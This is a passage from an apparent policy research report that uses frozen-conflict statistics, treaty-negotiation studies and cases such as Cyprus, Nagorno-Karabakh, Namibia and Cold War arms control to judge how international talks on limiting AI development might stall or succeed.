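One result looks solid. Conflicts involving a de facto state ended at the same rate as conflicts between recognised states, about 1.7% a year (6 endings in 360 case-years against 13 in 762), although disputes over recognition might be expected to be harder to settle. The de facto state conflicts ended peacefully less often, but with only two such settlements, the difference is weak evidence.

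Renewed war ended only a handful of frozen conflicts, according to Ludvik and Bahenský's *Russia Ukraine Frozen Conflict*, and each time the winner captured the loser's capital and imposed a new regime. The data end in 2011, so they do not include Azerbaijan's recapture of Nagorno-Karabakh in 2023.

### Do old deadlocks become harder to end?

In Fearon's simplest model, a deadlock's chance of ending in a given period doesn't depend on how long it has already lasted. In the version where governments hide how much the deadlock hurts them, that chance falls over time, because the parties that suffer most give up early. The frozen conflicts allow a rough test of these predictions.

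| Age of the conflict | Case-years | Endings | Ending rate per year | Rate if Iraq in 2003 counts once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 years | 393 | 4 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 to 20 years | 281 | 7 | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| 20 to 30 years | 184 | 5 | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Over 30 years | 264 | 3 | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The rate at which conflicts end does not fall steadily as they age. It seems to rise after the first decade, but mostly because of Iraq. The figure for conflicts aged 20 to 30 is based on five endings, and the figure for the oldest conflicts on three. A constant rate of 1.7% would have produced about seven endings in the first decade, compared with the four observed, and between four and five after the thirtieth year, compared with three. Chance could easily account for these differences.

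That does not quite refute the falling rate, because the way conflicts enter the list could hide it. The definition requires a dispute to be protracted, so if two countries fight a war and sign a proper peace a few months later, the conflict never counts as frozen. Leaving out these quick endings probably makes the first-decade rate lower than it would be if the count began with every ceasefire. Easier conflicts also leave the sample first, so stubborn ones make up a growing share of those that remain. This alone would make the overall rate fall even if no single conflict became harder to settle.

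Evidence from only 19 endings suggests that a frozen conflict that has lasted 30 years is about as likely to end next year as one that has lasted five. Forecasters therefore should not assume that an old deadlock is overdue for settlement.

### How long treaty talks take

Most research on how long negotiations last covers treaties, especially trade treaties. In *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?* (2012), Moser and Rose studied 88 regional trade agreements signed between 1988 and 2009. They searched news archives for the day governments announced that talks would begin and the day they reached a deal. The gap averaged 28 months but varied considerably.

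They analysed the gaps with a Cox model, which estimates how much each factor raises or lowers the rate at which talks conclude, without assuming how the underlying rate changes over time. Their estimates imply that doubling the number of countries cut this rate by about 36% at any given moment. Talks between countries in different regions concluded at half the rate of talks within one region. Doubling the countries' trade as a share of the economy raised the rate by about half, and doubling income per head raised it by almost a fifth. Population size made no measurable difference, nor did the presence of the United States or the European Union.

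Going from 2 countries to 64 is five doublings, which would cut the rate to about a ninth of its bilateral level. Moser and Rose were therefore pessimistic about worldwide trade talks. The first round of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, in 1947, had 23 participants and took six months. The Uruguay Round had 123 and took 91 months, and the Doha Round, with 153, was unfinished after more than 123 months. But the agenda also grew from round to round, and two rounds that each had 26 participants took 16 and 22 months, so one cannot tell from nine rounds how much of the delay came from the number of countries.

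*On the Path to Trade Liberalisation* found that trade talks took longer when the agreement contained more provisions beyond ordinary tariff cuts, and when political constraints at home were tighter. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff, 2015) found that, in a random sample of agreements from different issue areas, those without an end date took twice as long to negotiate as short-term ones.

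This is the pattern Fearon's model predicts, and a random sample is better evidence for it than Fearon's own comparison of border disputes with currency support. The model also gets the size of the effect about right. In the earlier example, an agreement that expired after five years cut the expected delay from five years to about two. However, governments choose whether to include an end date, and they may do so when the subject is minor or when they already trust each other, in which case the talks would be quick anyway.

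The evidence outside trade is thinner. Simonelli (2011), in *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*, used data on 168 agreements to compare talks by who made the first proposal. When an intergovernmental organisation such as the United Nations did, security talks took longer and talks on other subjects took less time. Perhaps these organisations propose the first draft on a security question when no powerful state wants to, and the talks are slow because those states lack interest. The finding alone doesn't show whether this is the reason or whether such organisations are bad at starting security talks.

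### Talks that never produced a treaty

Moser and Rose's sample contains 88 agreements, all of them signed. It therefore excludes talks that failed and talks that were still going on when the data ended. For example, talks on a Free Trade Area of the Americas involved 34 countries, missed their 2005 deadline and never produced a treaty. Because of this survivor problem, the sample shows how long successful talks took but not whether talks are likely to succeed, which forecasters usually want to know.

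As with censored cases, leaving these talks out makes the ending rate look too high. The 19 frozen conflicts that ended by 2011 lasted 19 years on average. If Klosek and colleagues had listed only those conflicts, the ending rate would have appeared to be 5.2% a year, and the chance of an ending within five years would have appeared to be 23% instead of 8%.

The same arithmetic gives an implausible forecast for trade agreements. An average of 28 months corresponds to a rate of 43% a year and an 88% chance of a deal within five years. That average covers only signed agreements, so applying the forecast to a live negotiation assumes that the talks will succeed. Correcting it would require the number of failed talks, which a register of signed agreements does not record.

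The same problem may bias some of the other findings. If talks among many countries often collapse, only the easiest of them end up in the sample, and Moser and Rose probably underestimate how much having more countries slows talks. They treat their estimate as grounds for pessimism, and including the collapsed talks would strengthen the case for it.

Arı's *Peace Negotiations in Civil Conflicts* (2022) follows each pair of government and rebel group in civil wars from 1975 to 2013, including years without talks and talks that failed. A pair can move from no contact or secret contacts to formal negotiation, and then either reach a peace agreement or return to an earlier stage.

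Senegal's conflict with the separatist movement MFDC shows why this matters. A widely used catalogue of armed conflicts includes a pair of warring sides only in years with at least 25 battle deaths, so the Senegalese conflict drops out six times between 1990 and the peace deal of 2004. The two sides held talks in 1991, 1996 and 2002, when deaths were below the threshold, and a study that relied on the catalogue would miss these talks. Talks often reduce fighting, so the threshold can exclude a conflict because the sides are negotiating. Applying Arı's method to treaties would mean listing every formal proposal to negotiate and following each one to a treaty, to abandonment or to the present day.

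### What comes just before a breakthrough

Duration studies use facts that hold throughout a negotiation, such as the number of countries, so they do not explain why talks that had been stalled for years began to move in a particular month. Druckman (2001), in *Turning Points in International Negotiation*, looked for the reasons by comparing 34 international negotiations on security, trade or economics, and political questions (including the environment).

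The method starts with a chronology of each negotiation. The analyst looks for departures, which Crump and Druckman, in *Turning points in multilateral trade negotiations on intellectual property*, define as clear changes from the earlier pattern, in the form of a decision by one or more parties. The analyst then records three things about each departure:

- what came before it, which may be an outside event, a substantive change such as a new idea about the content of the deal, or a procedural one such as a new format for the talks;
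- whether the change was abrupt;
- whether it moved the parties towards agreement or away from it, at once and later on.

Turning points in security talks usually followed outside events, which led to abrupt changes and then typically to movement towards agreement. In political and trade talks, they usually followed the negotiators' own decisions on substance or procedure. Druckman links the difference to governments' caution on security, where they tend to react to events rather than take the first step.

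Druckman told Walker in *Justice, Turning Points, and Bridging Research and Practice* that his interest in the subject began with an extreme case, the American talks with Spain over military bases in the 1970s. The talks should have taken about two weeks. Spain's government wanted American help to join NATO and held up the bases agreement to get it, and the delegations broke off talks four times. Spain's dictator, Francisco Franco, died in November 1975, and the two countries signed an agreement in late January 1976. The talks lasted a year and a half, and no proposal made at the table ended them.

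*Turning Points and International Environments*, a later study of talks under the World Trade Organization and its predecessor, found that turning points among ministers all had internal causes, mostly procedural. In the committees, where specialists work on the text, the causes were generally internal and substantive. One possible reading is that a change of procedure may be enough to move ministers who already have workable options.

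These studies are hard to use for forecasting because they start from the turning point and look backwards. Suppose a security deadlock breaks in its tenth year, just after a change of government in one of the countries, and four earlier changes of government had made no difference. A study of turning points would record that an outside event came first, but a forecaster would want to know that changes of government broke the deadlock only one time in five. Druckman acknowledges this problem, and later ran laboratory experiments to see whether turning points can be predicted.

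Druckman and Olekalns (2026), in *The role of turning points in international agreements*, stress that a turning point may move talks towards agreement or away from it, and that its effects are hard to trace in long negotiations where alliances and pressures keep shifting. A forecaster who expects some shock to hit a security negotiation is probably right, but that doesn't show whether the shock will make agreement more or less likely.

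### What causes multilateral deadlocks

In *Deadlocks in Multilateral Negotiations*, Narlikar asked why talks among many states get stuck. The book's contributors applied the same six explanations to cases that included the Doha Round, the climate negotiations and the dispute over Kosovo. They most often attributed deadlock to an even balance of power, and almost as often to domestic pressure.

An even balance of power can arise in different ways, according to the University of Cambridge. In the Doha Round, China, India and Brazil had become strong enough to resist the United States, the European Union, Canada and Japan, which had once dominated trade talks. Over Kosovo, outside powers supported each side and evened out a contest that might otherwise have been one-sided. This suggests that the first kind of deadlock may need a new coalition, while the second needs the patrons to change their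 minds. Narlikar adds that negotiators sometimes do just as well by working around the main dispute and settling less emotional side issues. Under the definition used here, the deadlock would remain, though it might be easier to break later.

These findings are better evidence of what deadlocks look like than of what causes them. Nearly every multilateral negotiation involves domestic pressure, and many involve rivals of similar strength. To show that a balance of power causes deadlock, a researcher would need to know how often evenly balanced talks succeeded, but these cases were chosen because they got stuck. The book's closing chapter, *Case studies as evidence* (Druckman and Narlikar, 2010), questions whether case studies can decide between rival explanations, but says the book's cases do show how the causes interact. For instance, domestic pressure may matter most when no country is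 strong enough to override the others' lobbies.

### How far AI differs from these samples

None of this research covers AI negotiations. Using the ending rates for frozen conflicts to forecast a deadlock means assuming that the thing in dispute stays more or less the same, as a disputed province does over 30 years. In the AI talks, both the stake and the danger can change within months, and in Gan's model the countries would willingly keep to a pause for less than two years. In Fearon's model, whether a deadlock ends sooner depends on whether the losses from delay are growing faster than the prize for holding out, and an average over past conflicts doesn't show that.

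The samples also mix levels of agreement. None of the duration estimates is for binding limits with verification, which the strictest AI proposals require. A trade agreement that cuts tariffs is a poor guide to a deal that would open military data centres to foreign inspectors. The data do not include companies as parties, although a few firms decide which AI models are trained.

The effects of an agreement's design may apply better to AI. Fewer parties, a limited term and a narrower agenda were all associated with faster deals, and there is no obvious reason why AI would reverse that. On this evidence, a two-country agreement that expires after five years would take less time to negotiate than a permanent one among a hundred states. But nearly all of these effects come from talks that ended in a signed agreement, so they show what speeds up a deal between governments that are willing to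 make one. It is unclear whether the same design choices make any difference when governments are unwilling.

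## Frozen conflicts in Cyprus, Nagorno-Karabakh and Namibia

Only about 2% of frozen conflicts end in a given year, but that figure does not explain why some outlast the people who started them and others end within a decade. The deadlock over Cyprus has lasted since 1974. Azerbaijan ended the one over Nagorno-Karabakh by force in 2023, after 29 years. South Africa, Cuba and Angola settled the future of Namibia by agreement in 1988, ten years after the United Nations had set out the terms. Comparing these cases helps show what each party stood to gain by waiting, but not how common each outcome is, because they were chosen for their different outcomes.

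### Cyprus since 1974

In July 1974 the Cypriot National Guard, led by officers from Greece, overthrew the island's president to unite Cyprus with Greece. Turkey invaded and within a month held more than a third of the island. Most Greek Cypriots in the north fled south, and most Turkish Cypriots moved north. The northern administration declared itself a state in 1983, but only Turkey recognises it.

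The two communities' leaders agreed in 1977 to aim for a federation. They have never agreed on its terms: how to share power, how much land the north would give back, who would recover lost property, and whether Turkey could keep troops on the island and a right to intervene.

Both sides in Cyprus can tolerate the lack of a settlement. There has been very little fighting since 1974. The Greek Cypriots run the only recognised government and have a much richer economy. The Turkish Cypriots suffer more, because they are isolated and depend on Turkey for money, but they govern themselves, and Turkish troops protect them from a repeat of the attacks of the 1960s. Each community would prefer a settlement on its own terms, but would rather keep the present arrangement than accept the other side's terms.

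The Cyprus conflict looked ripe in early 2004. Cyprus was due to join the European Union on 1 May, and Turkey wanted membership talks of its own. According to the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on his mission of good offices in Cyprus* (2004), Turkey's prime minister, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, told Secretary-General Kofi Annan in January that the Turkish side would stay "one step ahead" in the effort. The Greek Cypriot president, Tassos Papadopoulos, told Annan a few days later that he wanted a solution before 1 May. Zartman advised looking for such statements, and both sides had made them.

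In February the parties accepted an unusual procedure in which they would negotiate until late March, Annan would settle whatever they had left open, and each community would vote on the result. This took the veto away from the leaders, who made little use of the negotiating time. The Greek Cypriots presented one long paper after another and declined to rank their demands. The Turkish Cypriots began by proposing changes that would have overturned key parts of the plan.

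The technical work went much better. Almost 300 Cypriots from both sides, with about 50 UN experts, completed 131 laws and cooperation agreements, planned a federal government with 6,181 posts, and recommended a flag from 1,506 entries. So the island did not stay divided for lack of a detailed text.

On 24 April 2004 the Greek Cypriots rejected the UN's reunification plan by three to one, and the Turkish Cypriots approved it by two to one. It needed the approval of both communities, so it failed. President Papadopoulos had urged voters on television to reject it. The Government of Cyprus' *The Cyprus Question* says the plan was rejected because the final version met nearly all of Turkey's demands and because the full text, almost 10,000 pages long, appeared on the UN's website only hours before the vote.

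Those are reasonable complaints, but the Greek Cypriots also had little to lose by voting no. EU leaders had decided in 1999 that a settlement would not be a condition of membership, so the Republic of Cyprus would join a week after the referendum whatever the result. Once inside, the Greek Cypriots would have a veto over Turkey's application, so they could expect better terms later. The Turkish Cypriots could share fully in membership only if both sides voted yes.

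Waiting was also cheap. In Fearon's model, cutting the yearly cost of delay to a quarter makes the expected delay four times as long.

The next serious attempt began in 2015. The two leaders exchanged maps of their preferred internal boundary, which no earlier leaders had done, and Cyprus Mail reports that both sides took this as a sign the process was nearing its "end game". A conference reconvened at Crans-Montana in Switzerland on 28 June 2017, with the foreign ministers of Greece, Turkey and Britain present. It closed in early July without agreement, largely because the parties could not settle the future of Turkey's troops and its right to intervene.

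Each side blamed the other. The TRNC Ministry of Foreign Affairs, which speaks for the Turkish Cypriot administration, objected to the UN's report on the talks for finding that all sides lacked political will. Turkey's foreign minister said there was "no point in insisting on these parameters any longer", according to Avrupa Times' *Cavusoglu*. The Turkish Cypriot leader elected in 2020 went further and demanded recognition of two separate states. The parties had come closer to a settlement than ever before, but within three years they were further apart than when they started. Nearly reaching a deal is therefore a poor reason to expect success at the next attempt.

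The Turkish Cypriot leader, Tufan Erhürman, now supports a federation again. On 9 November 2026 he and President Nikos Christodoulides agreed to open two more crossing points between north and south (Cyprus Mail, *‘An important step’ towards ‘the ultimate goal’, Christodoulides says of tripartite*, 2026). An earlier agreement to open four came to nothing (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN chief to host Cypriot leaders in New York*). Secretary-General António Guterres is due to host both leaders on 10 December and hopes to restart full negotiations before his term ends on 31 December. If he succeeds, the parties will have agreed only to talk, which is the lowest level of agreement, and the terms of a federation will still be open after 52 years. That is long but not exceptional, because about two in five frozen conflicts would last at least 52 years if they ended at a constant 1.7% a year.

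### Nagorno-Karabakh, 1994 to 2023

Nagorno-Karabakh was a mostly Armenian region of Soviet Azerbaijan. Fighting over it began in 1988 and grew into a war between Armenia and Azerbaijan. When a ceasefire took hold in May 1994, Armenian forces held most of the region and a wide belt of Azerbaijani districts around it, from which more than half a million people had fled. The main dispute was over who would govern Karabakh. Azerbaijan offered it autonomy, but the Armenians wanted independence or union with Armenia.

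France, Russia and the United States led the mediation through the Minsk Group. They proposed many versions of the same deal, in which the Armenians would return the surrounding districts in exchange for security guarantees and an eventual decision on Karabakh's status. The mediators thought agreement was close at meetings in Key West in 2001 and Kazan in 2011.

The Armenians already held the land, so the stalemate suited them as long as they could defend it. Armenia's first president, Levon Ter-Petrosyan, doubted they could. In 1997 he argued in public that Armenia should accept a step-by-step settlement because its position would only get worse. His ministers forced him out of office a few months later, and his successors did not repeat the argument.

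Azerbaijan suffered far more than Armenia from the stalemate, but it had three times the population and, from the mid-2000s, a large income from oil. President Ilham Aliyev set out to spend more on defence than Armenia's entire state budget, and by about 2011 he did. Azerbaijan was the rising country in Fearon's commitment problem, and it had no reason to sign away Karabakh when it expected to be able to take it.

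In a 2018 case study of Nagorno-Karabakh, Smetana and Ludvík found that neither the Armenian nor the Azerbaijani public supported concessions, which made a negotiated end unlikely. They also found that Moscow was managing the status quo in a way that kept either diplomacy or fighting from settling the conflict. The first finding held up, but the second was out of date by 2020, when Armenia and Azerbaijan went to war.

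On 27 September 2020 Azerbaijan attacked with Turkish support and drones that the Armenian defences could not stop. In 44 days it recaptured much of the surrounding belt and part of Karabakh. Russia then brokered a truce that required Armenia to hand over the rest of the belt and brought in about 2,000 Russian peacekeepers. The Armenians had given up more land than the mediators had ever asked of them, and they received no promise about Karabakh's status in return.

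By 2023 Russia was preoccupied with its war in Ukraine, and Azerbaijan had been blocking the only road from Armenia to Nagorno-Karabakh for months. Azerbaijan attacked again on 19 September, and the local authorities surrendered within a day. Nearly all of the region's Armenians, more than 100,000 people, fled to Armenia. The deadlock ended without the parties ever agreeing on the main disputed point. The Minsk Group continued to exist formally until 2025.

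A forecaster in 2011 could have seen from Armenia's and Azerbaijan's defence budgets that time favoured Azerbaijan, but this shift in power was a better guide to how the deadlock would end than to when. Azerbaijan waited nine more years to attack, until it had the drones, Turkey's backing and some confidence that Russia would not fight for Karabakh.

Armenia and Azerbaijan moved closer to peace once they were no longer arguing about Karabakh. Their foreign ministers initialled a treaty in Washington on 8 August 2025, and their leaders signed a non-binding joint declaration alongside President Trump. Azerbaijan will not sign the treaty until Armenia changes its constitution, whose preamble refers to an older document calling for union with Karabakh. Azerbaijan's foreign minister has said that the treaty could be signed a day after the change takes effect (Ashirov, 2026, *Azerbaijan says peace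 treaty with Armenia could be signed immediately*).

Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, published a draft constitution on 23 November 2026 that drops the preamble reference Azerbaijan objects to. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Armenia proposes new constitution to remove preamble offending Azerbaijan*, he needs at least six opposition legislators to reach the two-thirds majority that can call a referendum, and the main opposition parties have so far rejected the draft. He has promised to resign if voters turn it down. A vote may not come soon. In October, Azadlıq Radiosu's *Paşinyan vaxt qazanmaq üçün referendumu indiki hakimiyyət müddətinin sonuna saxlayacaq* reported that Pashinyan had spoken of settling the matter by 2031, while Aliyev had warned that the peace was fragile. More than three years after Azerbaijan won outright, the two countries still have no binding treaty.

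### Namibia and Angola, 1978 to 1988

South Africa had ruled Namibia since the First World War and refused to leave. In 1978 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 435, a plan for a ceasefire, elections under UN supervision and independence. South Africa accepted the plan in principle and then found reasons to delay it. Meanwhile SWAPO, the Namibian independence movement, was fighting from bases in Angola. Angola's left-wing government relied on Cuban troops against South African raids and against UNITA, a rebel army that South Africa supported.

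From 1981 Chester Crocker, the American official in charge of African affairs, proposed that Cuban troops leave Angola in exchange for South Africa leaving Namibia. Diplomats called this linkage, and it was unpopular because Resolution 435 did not mention Cuban troops and Namibia's independence was supposed to be unconditional. The Security Council rejected linkage in 1983. Critics thought it gave South Africa an excuse to stay, and it probably did for several years.

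But linkage also matched what the two governments feared. Angola wanted the Cuban troops because of the South Africans, as its officials were still telling Crocker in January 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988). South Africa said it could not leave Namibia while the Cubans were next door. Because each side kept its troops in response to the other's, neither could safely withdraw first, but a timetable for leaving together could satisfy both.

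The parties were slow to act on this idea. Fidel Castro and then South Africa accepted it in 1986, according to ADST's *The Search for Peace in Southern Africa* (2014), a collection of American diplomats' recollections. Two years later the talks were still stuck. Agreeing in principle had not required either government to give anything up, and each still hoped to improve its position by fighting.

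That hope faded when South African and UNITA forces besieged the Angolan town of Cuito Cuanavale in 1987–88 and failed to take it. Castro sent reinforcements, and Cuban units moved south towards the Namibian border. South Africa now faced a bigger war, to be fought with ageing aircraft that an arms embargo kept it from replacing and white conscripts whose deaths would be unpopular at home. Cuba and Angola could not expect to drive South Africa out of Namibia without unacceptable losses.

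Writers disagree about what the battle proved. The political scientist Horace Campbell argues that South Africa's decisive defeat, not Crocker's persistence, produced the accord. Phambili, a South African publication of the time, described a dramatic reversal within one year. Zartman (2001), in *The Timing of Peace Initiatives*, describes a stalemate, reached when both sides had escalated and neither had won. South Africa always denied that it had lost. The disagreement matters less for explaining the timing, because on either account South Africa's government stopped believing in 1988 that more fighting would get it better terms.

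The superpowers had changed their minds as well. The Soviet Union had armed Angola for more than a decade, but Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to spend less abroad and improve relations with Washington. The wars in Angola and Namibia were high on the agenda when he met Ronald Reagan in Moscow at the end of May 1988, and Soviet diplomats were on hand throughout the talks that followed. As in Cambodia three years later, the local parties had reason to think their patrons would not fund the war indefinitely.

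Talks opened in London in May and took ten rounds, according to Kaela's *Behind Linkage Diplomacy*. Brittain's *Cuba and Southern Africa* reports that Crocker told the New York Times a month before the American election that the parties had virtually agreed, and that the chief Cuban delegate immediately contradicted him. The three governments signed in Brazzaville about two months later, on 13 December, and in New York on 22 December.

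They did so without much trust. According to Country Studies' *Regional Accord*, South Africa worried that nobody could accurately verify the Cuban withdrawal, and that the troops might slip into Zambia and come back. SWAPO worried that South Africa would sabotage the elections. The accords dealt with this by spreading the departure of some 50,000 Cubans over 27 months, monitored by UN observers. That puts the accords at the highest level of agreement, binding limits with verification. Namibia became independent in March 1990, largely on the 1978 terms, and the last Cubans left in May 1991. Angola's civil war continued until 2002 because UNITA had not been a party to the deal.

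In January 1988, after ten years of failed negotiations over Namibia and a new battle, a forecaster would reasonably have given a settlement that year a very low chance. The parties did settle that year, but the same reasoning would have been right about Cyprus in almost every year since 1974.

### What carries over to AI

Stalemates last when the parties can tolerate them, and so far governments can tolerate the one over AI. Nobody is fighting a war over it, and the main risk of not agreeing is a future accident, which would hurt the public at least as much as the leaders who could have prevented it. Cyprus also shows that an outside reward persuades a government to agree only if refusing means losing the reward. If the United States relaxed its chip export controls before China had accepted any limits, it might repeat the EU's mistake with Cyprus of giving the reward before getting an agreement.

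Nagorno-Karabakh is the more worrying precedent. If either the United States or China believes it will soon be well ahead, it has the same reason to wait that Azerbaijan had, and the other may not notice in time that the terms on offer are the best it will get. Talks could end this way without a war if a developer in one country trained the kind of model the negotiators were trying to prevent, and the forum could go on meeting afterwards.

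Two AI rivals that each say they must continue because the other does could follow the Namibian deal and slow down in stages, with each step depending on the last. But a slowdown would be easier to reverse than a troop withdrawal. It takes months to bring 50,000 soldiers back across an ocean, and everyone can see them coming. A company that has stopped training a model can start again in days, possibly unobserved.

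Territorial disputes differ from AI negotiations mainly in that the territory stays the same. The 2017 Cyprus negotiators could build on the 2004 plan, and in 1989 the UN carried out a plan for Namibia that was over a decade old. A limit on AI training would become outdated. Even at Barnett's slowest rate of progress, threefold a year, in three years a run of 10²⁶ operations would produce what now takes 2.7 × 10²⁷, which is above the loosest ceiling in any of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. Progress may well slow down, but a draft treaty could become useless long before the parties were ready to sign it.

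The subject of the AI dispute could therefore change every year or two. That might help negotiations, if a frightening incident made the stalemate painful, or it might leave negotiators always working on last year's problem. We can't judge which is more likely from the rate at which frozen conflicts end.

Land is also easier to win than a lead in AI. Azerbaijan ended its dispute by taking the territory, but no country can take away what its rival's engineers know. Voters also probably care more about territory than about limits on computation. Ter-Petrosyan lost his office over Karabakh, and Pashinyan has staked his on changing the preamble to Armenia's constitution. A leader who accepted a limit on training runs would have less to fear from the public than they did, but more to fear from a few companies.

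## Stalled treaty talks on nuclear tests, missiles, fissile material, landmines and fishing subsidies

Arms control and trade talks resemble the AI negotiations more closely than a border dispute does, because the parties argue about what each may build or subsidise and how the others could check. Governments finished four of the five talks, after between two and 38 years, by setting aside part of the dispute or going ahead without the states that objected. Talks on fissile material, the plutonium and enriched uranium in nuclear weapons, have hardly started. Like the three frozen conflicts, these cases are not a random sample, but they show what governments gave up to get an agreement.

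### Nuclear tests, 1958 to 1963

Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain exploded 231 nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). Fallout from one American test sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat in 1954, and people in many countries began to demand a ban. In the summer of 1958 scientists from both blocs met in Geneva and concluded that about 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric tests as small as one kiloton and 90% of underground tests as small as five kilotons. The three powers stopped testing, and formal talks opened on 31 October.

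The talks stalled over underground tests. Seismic instruments could not always tell a small explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev thought the inspectors would be spies. He later wrote that they would have discovered that "we were in a relatively weak position". He had some reason to worry, since President Eisenhower saw inspections partly as a way to open up Soviet society.

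American scientists then made the problem look worse by reporting that a country could muffle an explosion a hundredfold or more in a huge underground cavity, as the National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans* recounts. The Soviet delegation dismissed this as an excuse to avoid a treaty. The Americans also said that their 1958 estimates of how well tests could be told from earthquakes had been too optimistic, but that claim turned out to be wrong.

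By the spring of 1960 the two sides had nearly agreed to ban everything except small underground tests, which they would suspend while their scientists studied how to detect them. They still had to settle the length of the suspension and the number of inspections, and planned to do so at a summit in Paris in May. On 1 May Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the summit collapsed.

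After that, the two sides disagreed over the number of inspections. The United States wanted up to 20 a year, while the Soviet Union would accept three, and later none. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and its delegation walked out the following January after 353 meetings, according to TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both Kennedy and Khrushchev, and each wrote to the other about trying again to agree on a test ban. In December Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year, apparently believing that an American negotiator had already accepted that number. The Americans lowered their demand from eight or ten to seven. Five was the obvious compromise, but neither leader proposed it. Kennedy was worried about the military, the weapons laboratories and Congress. Khrushchev told Western visitors that he had used up his credit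 with his colleagues by offering three. The two sides also disagreed about the number of automatic seismic stations and what inspectors would be allowed to do. The crisis had narrowed the gap from 17 inspections to four, but Khrushchev withdrew his offer in July 1963.

A narrower treaty got around the problem by banning only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries can detect from outside the testing state's territory, without inspectors. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed an atmospheric ban in September 1961, but the Soviet Union refused. It refused again in August 1962, when the offer also covered tests in space and under water, because testing could continue underground. Khrushchev accepted the idea on 2 July 1963. Negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July and finished the text ten days later, making two changes to the August 1962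 draft, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

The talks may have needed both the strong motive that the crisis supplied and a way round inspections, which the limited ban provided by leaving out underground tests. The limited ban had failed twice before the crisis, and the full ban failed even after it. But other changes by 1963 may also have helped. The nuclear powers had conducted a record 178 tests in 1962 (Kimball and Boese 2003, *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*) and may have felt less need for more in the atmosphere. Khrushchev was quarrelling with China, which was building its own bomb, and wanted to isolate it. In Washington, 34 senators had proposed a resolution urging a partial ban, according to a history from the UN's nuclear agency, the IAEA.

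The three governments signed the treaty on 5 August 1963. It was binding but had no verification provisions, because each side could rely on its own instruments. That puts it at the third level of agreement. The American military chiefs supported it in return for a vigorous programme of underground tests, and about two-thirds of all American nuclear tests took place after the treaty. Kimball and Boese add that it ended the most visible part of the arms race and so reduced public pressure for a full ban.

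A limit on AI training might work in the same way. Governments could agree to limit the large data centres that satellites can see and leave out small clusters and research on better algorithms. Developers would then put more effort into what the agreement left out, and voters might think the problem had been solved.

### The full test ban of 1996

The full ban took another 33 years. The superpowers agreed in 1974 to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, and President Carter later tried and failed to get a complete ban. Negotiations resumed in January 1994 in the Conference on Disarmament, a body in Geneva that works by consensus. By then the Cold War was over, and the United States, Russia and Britain had stopped testing. They could maintain their weapons with computer simulations and experiments that stopped short of a nuclear explosion, both of which the draft treaty allowed.

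India blocked consensus in August 1996. It objected that the draft nuclear test ban would leave the existing nuclear powers free to improve their weapons and did not commit them to disarm. Australia then took the same text to the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough. The Assembly adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to three, according to IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026).

This overcame India's veto on the text, but India could still block the treaty, which takes effect only when 44 named states, including India, have ratified it. By September 2026, 179 countries had ratified it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, but nine of the 44 had not, including the United States, China and India. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty has probably still had some effect, since only North Korea has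 tested a nuclear weapon this century. That restraint may not last, since the United States and Russia both threatened in late 2025 to resume testing, according to Lederer's *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026).

### Missiles in Europe, 1981 to 1987

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach any capital in Western Europe. NATO decided in December 1979 to station 572 American missiles in Europe from 1983 and to offer talks in the meantime. The talks opened in Geneva in November 1981. President Reagan offered to cancel the American missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped all of its own. Since the Soviet missiles were already in place and the American ones were not, many people thought this "zero option" was designed to fail.

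The Soviet side refused, and insisted on counting British and French missiles as well. In July 1982 the two chief negotiators worked out a compromise during a walk in the woods near Geneva, but both governments rejected it. When the first American missiles arrived in November 1983, the Soviet delegation walked out. The governments agreed in January 1985 to resume talks, which reopened in March, the day after Mikhail Gorbachev took power. The talks stalled again in October 1986, when Gorbachev made a deal conditional on limits to American missile defence. He dropped that condition in February 1987, and in December he and Reagan signed a treaty on much the same terms that Reagan had proposed in 1981.

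Historians and former officials have credited four pressures with this result, and the timing fits some better than others.

At first the American deployment had the opposite effect, because it caused the Soviet walkout. But until late 1983, Soviet leaders could hope that Western protesters would stop the missiles without any Soviet concession. Once the missiles were in place, the Soviet Union could get them removed only by giving something up. Without the deployment, it is hard to see why any Soviet leader would have scrapped the SS-20s.

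Perhaps two million people marched in protests across Western Europe in October 1983. The protests did not stop the missile deployment, and they may have prolonged the deadlock by encouraging Soviet hopes. They also gave NATO governments a reason to offer talks and keep a simple proposal open, so they probably influenced the terms.

Economic strain explains why the Soviet Union wanted a calmer relationship with the West, but it doesn't explain the timing of the deal. The economy had been weak since the 1970s, and Gorbachev's two predecessors faced the same American missiles without making a deal. The fall in oil prices in 1986 increased the strain at about the time of the deal, but the missiles the Soviet Union gave up accounted for only a small part of its military spending.

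Gorbachev's accession best fits the timing of the deal. He wanted to reform the economy and was willing to accept terms that older leaders thought humiliating. But his predecessor had already agreed to resume the talks, and Gorbachev himself held out over missile defence for two years. The deployment probably determined the deal's terms, and the change of leader its timing. A forecaster in 1983 could have seen that the Soviet leaders were old, but could hardly have known what the next one would want.

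The two sides made verification easier by banning the missiles completely. An earlier formula would have let each side keep 100 warheads outside Europe, which inspectors would have had to count. Under a complete ban, finding a single missile was enough to prove cheating. But the banned SS-20 looked just like the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes how inspectors told them apart with a device that measured neutrons from the warheads.

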